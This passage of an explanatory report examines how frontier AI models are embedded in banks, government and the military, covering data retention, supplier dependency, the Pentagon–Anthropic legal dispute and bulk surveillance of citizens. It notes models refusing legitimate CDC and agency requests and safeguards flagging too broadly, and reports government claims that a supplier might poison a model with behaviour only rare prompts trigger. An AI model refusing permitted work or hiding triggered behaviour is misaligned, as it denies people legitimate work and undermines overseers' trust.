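# How building advanced AI models into national security, infrastructure and business could shift power and weaken privacy

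## How AI models are built into institutions and who controls them

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Government departments, banks, infrastructure operators and other businesses use these models to read documents, write software, answer customers and analyse intelligence. Many of these institutions pay to use a model over a network, often through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, and have no copy of their own. This gives a private supplier, and any government with authority over that supplier, a role in work that the institution once did with its own staff on its own machines.

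### What institutions want from the models

Military and intelligence agencies are drawn to AI models for their speed. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, says frontier models could give a decisive advantage to analysts and planners, who must combine vast amounts of data under time pressure. In its AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, the US Department of Defense set the goal of an "AI-first" force in every component of the department, and accepted that moving too slowly is a greater risk than using systems that sometimes pursue the wrong objective. This goal does not show how many units use a model today.

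Advanced models are also sold for routine business work. When AWS began selling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it advertised a model that could work on coding tasks for long periods without help and read charts and tables in financial and legal files. Customers' conduct is better evidence than a seller's description. Many regulated firms found it hard to accept Anthropic's requirement that logs of their traffic be kept for 30 days, and a good number of them chose to negotiate. In its 2026 announcement *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic says that more than 100 customers helped design an alternative. It spoke with a quarter of the Fortune 100 (the hundred US companies with the largest revenue) and every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. These figures count firms that discussed terms. They do not measure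 how much of any firm's work runs on a model, and a bank with only one pilot project could be included.

AI models also tend to become more useful as they gain access to more data and systems. CNAS points out that a system that analyses intelligence well becomes more valuable when it has access to more data, as does a planning system when it is connected to command systems. An institution that gets good results from a narrow deployment therefore has a reason to expand it, and each expansion makes it more important who controls the model.

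### The path of one request

In a hypothetical example, a bank clerk asks an internal assistant to summarise a small company's loan file. The bank built the assistant using Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from several developers.

When a bank clerk asks an AI model about a loan, the bank's software turns the question into a prompt, the text sent to the model. It adds standing instructions that the clerk never sees and passages from the loan file. Microsoft says its own cloud service likewise fetches relevant data from a source the customer has connected and adds it to the prompt. A one-line question can therefore send names, debts and account histories outside the bank. Until the prompt is sent, the bank controls the process, including which staff may ask, which model answers and whether to keep a copy. An employer that buys a developer's finished product has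 fewer of these choices. In ChatGPT's business workspaces, OpenAI by default saves chats until the user deletes them. Employers on the Enterprise plan can set their own retention period, but it must be at least 90 days.

**The cloud company.** When AWS receives the prompt, it first checks the bank's data retention setting. According to *Data retention*, a page of AWS's technical documentation, each customer chooses how much AWS may store, from nothing upward, and each model has a minimum. If the bank has chosen zero retention and the model requires more, AWS blocks the request and returns an error. The bank can therefore refuse to let AWS store its data, but then it can't use some models.

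If the setting passes, AWS runs the model on its own machines. AWS's *Data protection* describes the separation that made Bedrock attractive to cautious customers. The developer delivers its software, and AWS copies it into accounts that only AWS operates. The developer cannot access those accounts, so it cannot see prompts, answers or logs.

**The model.** The answer comes from the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The bank cannot alter Fable 5's weights. Anthropic decides what the next version will be like, and the bank decides only whether to move to it. (Some services let a customer train an adapted copy on its own data. Microsoft reserves such a copy for the customer who made it.)

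Refusal at this step can mean passing the prompt to another model. At the June launch, when Fable 5's safeguards classed a prompt as harmful in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic has acknowledged that many users find the safeguards too broad. A bank engineer who asks a legitimate question about a weakness in the bank's own payment software might therefore get the older model's answer.

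When Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that the data had stayed inside AWS for every earlier model, and that this promise had helped Bedrock pass many companies' legal and procurement reviews. In the article, cloud security researcher Chris Farris objected that AWS had given up its neutral position between companies and model developers. He also warned European customers that US legal requests could reach logs held by Anthropic.

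AWS has since changed how it handles Fable 5 traffic. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it now keeps all of this traffic for up to 30 days and sends none of it to Anthropic. AWS staff may read what automated classifiers flag. Customers on the old setting did not have to do anything, so the people who could read a loan file sent by the same software changed between June and the autumn without any action by the customer.

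Anthropic wants a log because serious misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, some of them opened with stolen credentials. The company is defending its own policy, but its reasoning is sound, because a filter that checks each request alone and then discards it cannot connect fifty requests that each look harmless. The drawback is that the log contains loan files. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an alternative that the banks helped design, lets customers keep the log in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems still scan the log and send warnings to the customer's staff. Until that alternative is ready, eligible customers may use Fable 5 with zero retention. In its support page *Covered Models*, Anthropic reserves the right to modify or withdraw this concession, and it continues to screen all traffic in real time whatever the storage terms.

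Other suppliers have different rules on who can read and keep customers' prompts. Microsoft hosts models from OpenAI and others. It does not give OpenAI the prompts, but its own authorised employees can read those that its monitoring has flagged. Approved customers can turn off this human review and check a setting to confirm that storage has stopped. When a company buys from OpenAI directly, OpenAI can keep its data for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it, according to wording preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms. OpenAI offers zero retention to organisations that qualify, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

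The model's answer returns by the same route as the prompt. Microsoft screens answers as well as prompts, so it can block the answer to a prompt it let through. If the answer passes, the bank's application shows the summary to the clerk and may save a copy in the bank's records.

Several parties can end this arrangement. The bank can cancel. AWS may suspend a customer that breaks its terms or doesn't answer its emails about possible violations. The developer can withdraw a model, and a government can force it to. On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from Fable 5 and the related but less restricted Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The company saw no way to comply except to disable both models for all customers, including Americans.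 On July 1, Fortune (2026) reported that access had been restored after the government relaxed its controls.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. It said companies whose software moves to the newest model automatically were especially exposed. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, so a bank whose assistant ran on Fable 5 could keep it running, with some loss of quality, only if it could switch back to the older model.

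### Three forms of deployment

The clerk's bank uses a hosted model, which runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud company. Defence and intelligence agencies also run models on closed networks, which have no connection to the public internet. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. Different parties hold the powers along the path in each case.

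| Power | Commercial hosted model | Closed government network | Open-weight model on the user's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read prompts and answers | Customer; cloud company or developer, depending on the terms | Government; the developer has no access, by Anthropic's account | User |
| Change the model | Developer | Developer, with the consent of government and cloud company, by Anthropic's account | User |
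| Refuse a request | Customer, cloud company, developer | Government; the developer too where its safeguards keep running | User |
| End the service | Customer, cloud company, developer, or a government by order | Government; the developer can decline to supply new versions | User |

The middle column relies on suppliers' statements about themselves. Anthropic described its role in a lawsuit against the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk. That designation excludes a supplier from certain federal contracts on security grounds. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told the court that once the Pentagon has deployed the model, Anthropic cannot see how it is used and has no "kill switch". In an earlier filing quoted by AI News (2026), an Anthropic representative said the company could update the model only if the government and its cloud provider agreed.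 Anthropic had good reason to stress how little it controls, but the Pentagon was well placed to contradict a false description of its own network.

OpenAI describes a different agreement with the same department. It says that its models run only in the cloud and never on equipment in the field, that its own safeguards stay in operation, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances remain involved. If both accounts are accurate, the contract and the technical design determine who can refuse a request, not whether the network is closed.

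Open weights give the user the most control. No outside party reads the prompts, and the developer cannot recall a copy that someone has already downloaded. But the user has to provide the hardware, engineers and security, and loses an outside monitor who might notice an employee or intruder misusing the system. A user who runs the model on rented machines also gives up much of this independence. AWS offers OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on Bedrock and exempts them from the log-keeping it applies to OpenAI's other models, but it may suspend a customer's access to them, as it may with any model. The customer can still move the same weights to another host.

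### Leverage, privacy loss and dependency

Leverage is the ability to change what others do by supplying, restricting or withdrawing a model, or by using one in dealings with them. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) sorts power into economic, epistemic (power over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical forms. The list is useful because a supplier's price and a government's order work differently. The paper's larger thesis, that certain advanced AI systems have become centres of power in their own right, fits the clerk's request less well, because at every step of the request's path a company or a government holds the power to read, change, refuse or end it.

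Privacy loss is an increase in what an organisation can in practice find out about a person without their agreement. It can happen when a new party gains the right to read logged prompts. It can also happen without any new data, when a model makes it easy to search and combine records that were once too numerous for anyone to read.

An institution is dependent on a supplier when the time it needs to replace the supplier's service (*R*) is longer than the time it can go without that service before serious harm begins (*H*). Replacing the service means moving the function to another supplier, or back to people, and having it work acceptably, so *R* includes time for new contracts, testing and training as well as software. *R* and *H* differ by function, so one bank may be dependent for its fraud checks but not for its loan summaries. A tested fallback, like the older model in June, shortens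 *R*, but it helps less if it shares the fault that brought down the original.

Any one of these changes can happen without the others, as three invented cases show:

- *Leverage.* A developer offers an unusually good model for pricing storm damage to one insurer only. A rival insurer agrees to share its research on floods in return for access. It could have carried on with its old methods, and nobody learned anything about a policyholder.
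- *Privacy loss.* A town council runs an open-weight model on its own server over ten years of residents' letters and lists everyone who has mentioned debt or illness. No supplier is involved, the council could delete the system tomorrow without harm, and it has put no pressure on anyone. It still knows things about its residents that no official had ever had time to discover.
- *Dependency.* A railway has dismissed its translators and uses a hosted model to put public safety notices into four languages. It can run trains for two days without new notices and would need six weeks to arrange a substitute. Then a flood destroys the supplier's data centre. Nobody has threatened the railway, and the notices hold no personal data.

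These changes often reinforce one another. If the railway's supplier had known about the gap between two days and six weeks, it could have raised its price.

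## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic disagreed about what the military may do with Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in California in August and losing in Washington in September.

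The lawsuits put emails, internal memos and sworn statements on the public record. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These facts show in unusual detail how a government and the supplier of a frontier model try to control each other.

### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

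US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic makes for national security customers and supplies through partner companies' platforms. A Pentagon security agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a firm support classified projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

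Anthropic's usage policy, which contractually bars certain uses of its models, applied throughout. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. It never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

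The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff generative AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept an any-lawful-use clause, which would let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude for any purpose the law permits. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services.

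Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a series of emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On surveillance, the company argued that AI can do things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. A better model could resolve the concern about weapons but would make much of the concern about surveillance worse. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

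The argument soon became public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for hard limits on democratic governments' use of AI, and in February he gave the New York Times an interview. Newspapers reported on the talks, citing unnamed sources, and quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On February 24 Amodei and his head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. The government has not disputed Heck's account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but added that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none would ever hold a veto over it. He said nothing about Claude being unsafe or open to tampering. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working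 with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

These threats contradict each other, since a government has no reason to compel deliveries from a company it believes will sabotage them. Lin later treated the contradiction as evidence that the fear of sabotage was not genuine. As bargaining moves, however, the threats were compatible, because each gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing. The threat of compulsion also showed how much the Pentagon wanted the product.

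Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and went further, writing that no company that did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised this boycott.

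The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received the letter on March 4. That morning, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

### What Anthropic could see, change and enforce

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could remotely disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it felt that its limits had been crossed. Anthropic maintained that it could not see how the Pentagon used a deployed model, alter the model or switch it off. Lin's ruling gives Anthropic's claim more weight, because the government had every chance to contradict the company's sworn statements and did not.

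Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Similar safeguards in the commercial version of Claude can intervene while a user is working.

A model stays the same after it is deployed. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model and offer it as a replacement. The Pentagon and the cloud companies then test the new model with prompts that imitate real work, compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people, and decide whether to approve it. Anthropic answers questions about the tests but does not run or supervise them.

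The two restrictions therefore depended on the contract alone. If an analyst had used Claude to track Americans in bulk, Anthropic would have had no technical means to stop it and probably no way to learn of it unless someone disclosed it. Anthropic could then have complained, sued or declined to supply the next model, so "veto" is a strong word for the power it held.

A supplier does keep another kind of influence, because a model's training shapes its behavior wherever it runs. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) using the commercial version of Claude found that it refused some of their prompts. Choices made in training months earlier were enough to cause those refusals, without anyone at Anthropic touching the CDC's system. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin saw no evidence that the CDC suspected malice.

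The government's lawyers eventually based their case on this point. In a March 17 declaration, Michael had said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might poison a future version before delivery. Fortune (2026) reports that at a July 30 hearing, the government's lawyers described AI models as so enormous and opaque that the Pentagon could not properly evaluate them.

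That worry has some substance, because testers who try the prompts they expect to use can miss a behaviour that only a rare prompt triggers. But this difficulty applies to every frontier model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It also offered no evidence that the Pentagon's existing tests were too weak. The only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that officials no longer trusted it.

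### Two statutes, two courts, two results

Hegseth had based his designation on two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from the military's national security systems. Anthropic challenged that part of the designation in the federal trial court in California. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under that act can take its case straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

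The courts soon diverged. On March 26 Lin suspended the measures in her case, but on April 8 three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. In the order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges also wrote that a refusal by Anthropic had prompted the designation. That description mattered later, when the courts had to decide whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing to sign or for arguing its case publicly.

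The final rulings came a month apart.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, 2 to 1 |
| Test | Is there a risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system? | Was it reasonable to see a supply-chain risk, whatever the supplier's intentions? |
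| Reasoning | Open insistence on contract terms is not covert sabotage, and nothing in the record pointed to sabotage | Claude might refuse or fail during an operation, at a possible cost in lives |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The government acted on a refused contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic had no notice or chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a later chance to contest were enough |

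Lin began with section 3252's definition of the risk, which is that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, add malicious functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Congress passed the provision in 2010 because it feared that a global industry would let tampered parts into military networks. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence, terrorists and other hostile elements. Lin reasoned that a contractor that openly states its terms and argues for them is not engaging in this kind of subversion. If stubbornness in a negotiation were enough to make a contractor an "adversary", the word would no longer limit the secretary.

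She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps meant to catch errors. The statute requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth discussed no alternatives in his letters to Congress. The Pentagon's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating the contract with the company he was assessing. He produced it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the result.

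Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion for the D.C. Circuit. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Steptoe, describes a much more forgiving test. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Claude's capacity to fail the military was enough to count as a risk, even without malice.

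The majority relied mainly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. Both seem to match episodes that Lin had found unimpressive. The refusals look like those at the CDC, which involved the commercial model. As for the operation, the record before Lin showed that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with a software vendor, but not what the concern was or that Anthropic tried to stop anything. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. These facts show that a model can refuse unexpectedly and that its maker may ask awkward questions, which was enough under the D.C. Circuit's test, though they fall far short of proving a plan of sabotage.

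The rulings can both be right about the two statutes. Steptoe notes that the appeals court accepted Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, and her finding that Anthropic had none, but read section 4713 as not requiring one.

Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority cannot both be right about free speech, because they ruled on largely the same conduct. Lin relied on the government's own words in Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and in Hegseth's announcement, which attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology. The D.C. Circuit majority attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept a term the Pentagon considered essential.

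The majority's explanation has some merit. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing government work, and the Pentagon acted only when the talks reached a deadline. But in the California case, the government weakened this explanation by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model even after accepting the Pentagon's terms. Lin took this as an admission that signing would not have protected the company. If so, the refusal to sign cannot be the whole explanation.

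Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she read section 4713 as requiring the same malicious intent as section 3252, and so would have found the exclusion unlawful. (According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The summary is probably missing a "not", since that argument would make little sense as a ground for dissent.) Her remarks at the May 19 hearing are consistent with Steptoe's account. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she could see no "evidence of maliciousness", and Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Her colleagues dwelt on how unpredictable models are, and Judge Neomi Rao described Claude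 as "a fundamental black box".

As a result, the California ruling protects Anthropic from the designation under section 3252 and from the wider boycott, but the exclusion under section 4713 stands. National Law Review advises defence contractors to treat that exclusion as binding and to check for both direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's products. The exclusion's exact reach remains uncertain. In October Steptoe pointed out that the Pentagon had still not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly.

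On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that sided with the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that a three-judge panel's ruling is not always final.

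### A supplier's veto and a punished refusal

The Pentagon's case does not depend on Anthropic intending sabotage. Elected leaders, whom voters can remove, decide how to use military force under laws that a legislature writes and courts apply. Voters have no such power over Anthropic's management, and a company that prohibits two uses today could prohibit a third next year. Even a well-meaning supplier causes trouble if commanders cannot predict what it will do. An officer who doubts that a tool will work when needed has to plan as if it won't, which makes the tool much less useful even if nothing has gone wrong.

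Michael's best example came from a negotiating session on December 4, 2025. By his account, Anthropic said the Pentagon could call in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic was offering a concession, but to a military planner it means that an officer with minutes to act would have to phone a software company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, defended the Pentagon on similar grounds. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

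This gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from another company, and Lin agreed that it could. It may also justify putting the any-lawful-use clause into every AI contract. But it does not come close to justifying Hegseth's boycott, which would have barred an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to run its payroll. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld falls between these measures. It covers subcontractors as well as direct suppliers. The Pentagon says it needs this because Claude is often built into other companies' products, but Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors.

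Anthropic's side of the argument begins with a company's freedom to turn down a sale and explain why. That freedom matters more when the product is new and its maker knows best where it fails. If a company can lose government business for explaining a refusal, the next company with doubts about its model will keep quiet. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that the Pentagon's measures would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. Trade associations said their members feared the same treatment without findings or a hearing.

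More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. The company estimated that, if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. The government did not rebut the estimate, although it pointed to the company's growth after Lin suspended the measures. Unlike an ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms, the Pentagon could threaten the supplier's trade with third parties as well as take its own money elsewhere.

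Anthropic's position also has a weakness. A restriction that the company can't monitor or enforce gives Americans little protection against officials determined to break it, and a company can drop a restriction as freely as it adopted it. If existing law does not deal with AI surveillance, as Amodei argued, Congress could set a limit that binds every supplier and agency. Until it does, a contract may be the only place where the limit exists in writing, which makes the contract important but not sufficient.

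Much of the disagreement is about whether a limit announced in advance disrupts the buyer. If the Pentagon knows before it signs that Claude is unavailable for autonomous weapons, it can buy another system for that job, and nothing fails in the field. By that standard, the two written restrictions were a poor match for a supply-chain risk. Unexpected refusals by the model are a better match, because no one can plan around them. But an any-lawful-use clause does not prevent them, since a model from a supplier that accepts every term can still refuse a legitimate request or get it wrong.

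### How hard it was to remove Claude

Trump's order of February 27 tested the whole federal government's dependency on Claude in a single afternoon, and the results varied widely.

Civilian agencies acted within hours or days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the Treasury had removed them from its systems by the end of the following week. Nothing in Lin's account suggests that these agencies suffered serious harm. Some learned how much they relied on Claude only as they were removing it. The Department of Health and Human Services had announced that it would disable Claude, and on March 2 staff received instructions to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which would come first in an orderly change of supplier.

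The Pentagon allowed itself much longer. On March 5 its chief information officer gave all components 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Trump's order had also allowed six months, and it threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the transition. The government therefore estimated that replacing the products would take half a year. The threat suggests that officials did not think the military could go without the service for anything close to that long. On that evidence, the Pentagon depended on Claude for at least some of its work, despite Hegseth's remark about the many other vendors.

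Part of that work ran through the Maven Smart System. Palantir, a data-analysis company, builds and owns the software, and the Pentagon pays to use it. Maven puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on a shared map, where image-recognition models mark possible targets. Military staff use the system to check a target, match it with a weapon and send the proposal to a commander. A language model such as Claude lets them ask questions about this material in ordinary English and get summaries of long reports.

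A unit that uses Maven therefore relies on both Palantir and the developer of the language model. Palantir can replace the language model without changing the map, the data feeds or the procedures around them, but replacing Palantir would mean rebuilding all of those.

Even the smaller exchange takes time. Engineers write standing instructions for a particular model and adjust them until the answers are good enough. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions, so engineers have to adjust and test them again. On military systems, the Pentagon and its cloud providers must also evaluate the new model before anyone can use it operationally. The new supplier also needs the right security clearance. Anthropic took 18 months to get its clearance, but a company that already has one can skip that wait.

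It was also hard to identify where Claude had been used. Contractors had built it into products that they sold to the government, and some had used it to create products that no longer contained it. Trade associations told the California court that members with Anthropic-assisted work in their products had no clear guidance on what to do. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026), the Justice Department replied that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, but would stop Anthropic from being a formal subcontractor on the same system. Code that Claude has written can therefore stay in a system after Claude is removed, and the finished code needs nothing more from Anthropic.

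The removal was probably unfinished when the deadline arrived. On August 27, five days before the deadline, Lin described Anthropic's tools as "currently in use" at the Pentagon. The government had also argued that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. The Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but the government's statement about its own contracts is better evidence. In October, Steptoe expected the Pentagon to renew its demands that certain contractors remove Anthropic's products.

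The delay had causes besides engineering. Lin's March 26 order had suspended one of the two legal grounds for the removal, and the Pentagon had less reason to hurry while the outcome in court was uncertain. Some officials also still wanted a deal. The 180 days are best read as the Pentagon's initial estimate, and it remains uncertain how long replacing Claude in its most deeply embedded uses would take.

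### Several suppliers instead of one

On the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department with AI. Google and other companies also reached agreements in 2026. With several suppliers under contract, the Pentagon no longer has to start negotiating with a replacement when one of them refuses a term or goes out of business.

How much a contract with a second supplier reduces dependency varies with the task. As an invented example, suppose an intelligence unit can work for three days without its AI system before serious harm begins, and replacing the model takes 180 days, including 60 for negotiation. Having a signed contract with a second supplier cuts the wait to 120 days, but the unit is still dependent. It stops being dependent only if engineers have already connected the second model, tested it on the unit's own tasks and practised the change,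 so that the switch takes less than three days. A list of approved suppliers doesn't show whether anyone has done that work.

A second contract will also not help with a failure that both suppliers share. Two models may run in the same cloud company's data centres, so that one outage stops both. Both may also depend on Palantir's software to reach the user. If the models make similar mistakes, an analyst who checks one's answer against the other's could become more confident than she should be.

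Some models also have no equal at a given moment, so a government with several suppliers may still return to a company it excluded. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual strengths in cybersecurity. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on it. According to news reports cited in the California ruling, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to deploy it.

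The agreements give the Pentagon more leverage when a company objects to a use, because each additional supplier makes any one of them easier to drop. This helps keep military work continuous. It also makes a refusal like Anthropic's less likely to prevent the use, since the department can take the same request to a competitor that has already accepted every lawful purpose. The military's use of AI is then limited only by the law, the Pentagon's own rules, and any refusals the supplier has trained into its model.

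## AI analysis of bulk data about citizens

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon lets the military use its models for any lawful purpose. The company also says the agreement prevents mass surveillance of Americans, one of the two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. Both can be true only if the law already forbids what most people would call mass surveillance, or if the contract forbids something the law allows. At the end of February 2026 OpenAI relied on existing law, but a few days later it moved towards contract terms stricter than the law.

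### The first terms and the law behind them

On February 28 OpenAI published part of the contract. It required intelligence work involving private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, and with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and several other laws and orders. The contract also barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Because of the last five words, the ban seems to cover only monitoring that existing law already forbids.

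Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that existing law restricts the government much more when it demands data from a company than when it buys data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history. *Chatrie v. United States* extended this protection to much shorter periods in June 2026, because even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. Agencies maintain that these rulings do not apply when they buy similar data from a broker. This commercially available information includes phone locations collected by apps, browsing histories and financial transactions. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but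 the Senate did not take it up.

The Pentagon admits to buying such data but has not revealed how much. According to press reports cited by Just Security, US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and the Defense Intelligence Agency received location data from smartphones in the United States. Forbes reporter Brewster found that the Pentagon also has contracts with Babel Street, whose AI agents link social media posts to phone location histories.

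A 2024 policy framework directs intelligence agencies to take extra care with "sensitive" purchased data. But each agency decides for itself whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' information, and which protections to apply. In June 2026 President Trump replaced the previous administration's rules on AI in national security with a memorandum that requires agencies to respect civil liberties but doesn't specify how.

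Agencies also acquire Americans' data incidentally, while collecting intelligence on foreigners. When an agency records a phone call between a foreigner abroad and an American, it records the American too. Agencies can store such calls, according to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database. FISA forbids them to target the American intentionally, but it does not stop them from using everything they collect incidentally. In 2011 the court that oversees this surveillance approved rules allowing the National Security Agency (NSA) to search its collection for an American's phone number or email address.

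These rules mostly concern how an agency obtained each dataset, but much of the privacy loss comes later, when analysts combine the data. For example, one record placing a phone near a church on a Sunday morning would reveal little, but a year of records from the same phone would reveal where its owner sleeps, works and sees a doctor. Records from a million phones would reveal who met whom. Even if every purchase is legal, the combined data can be more intimate than the seven days of data in *Carpenter*. In the archived press report, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, said that much of what ordinary people would consider automated mass surveillance is legal.

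### What the amendment changed

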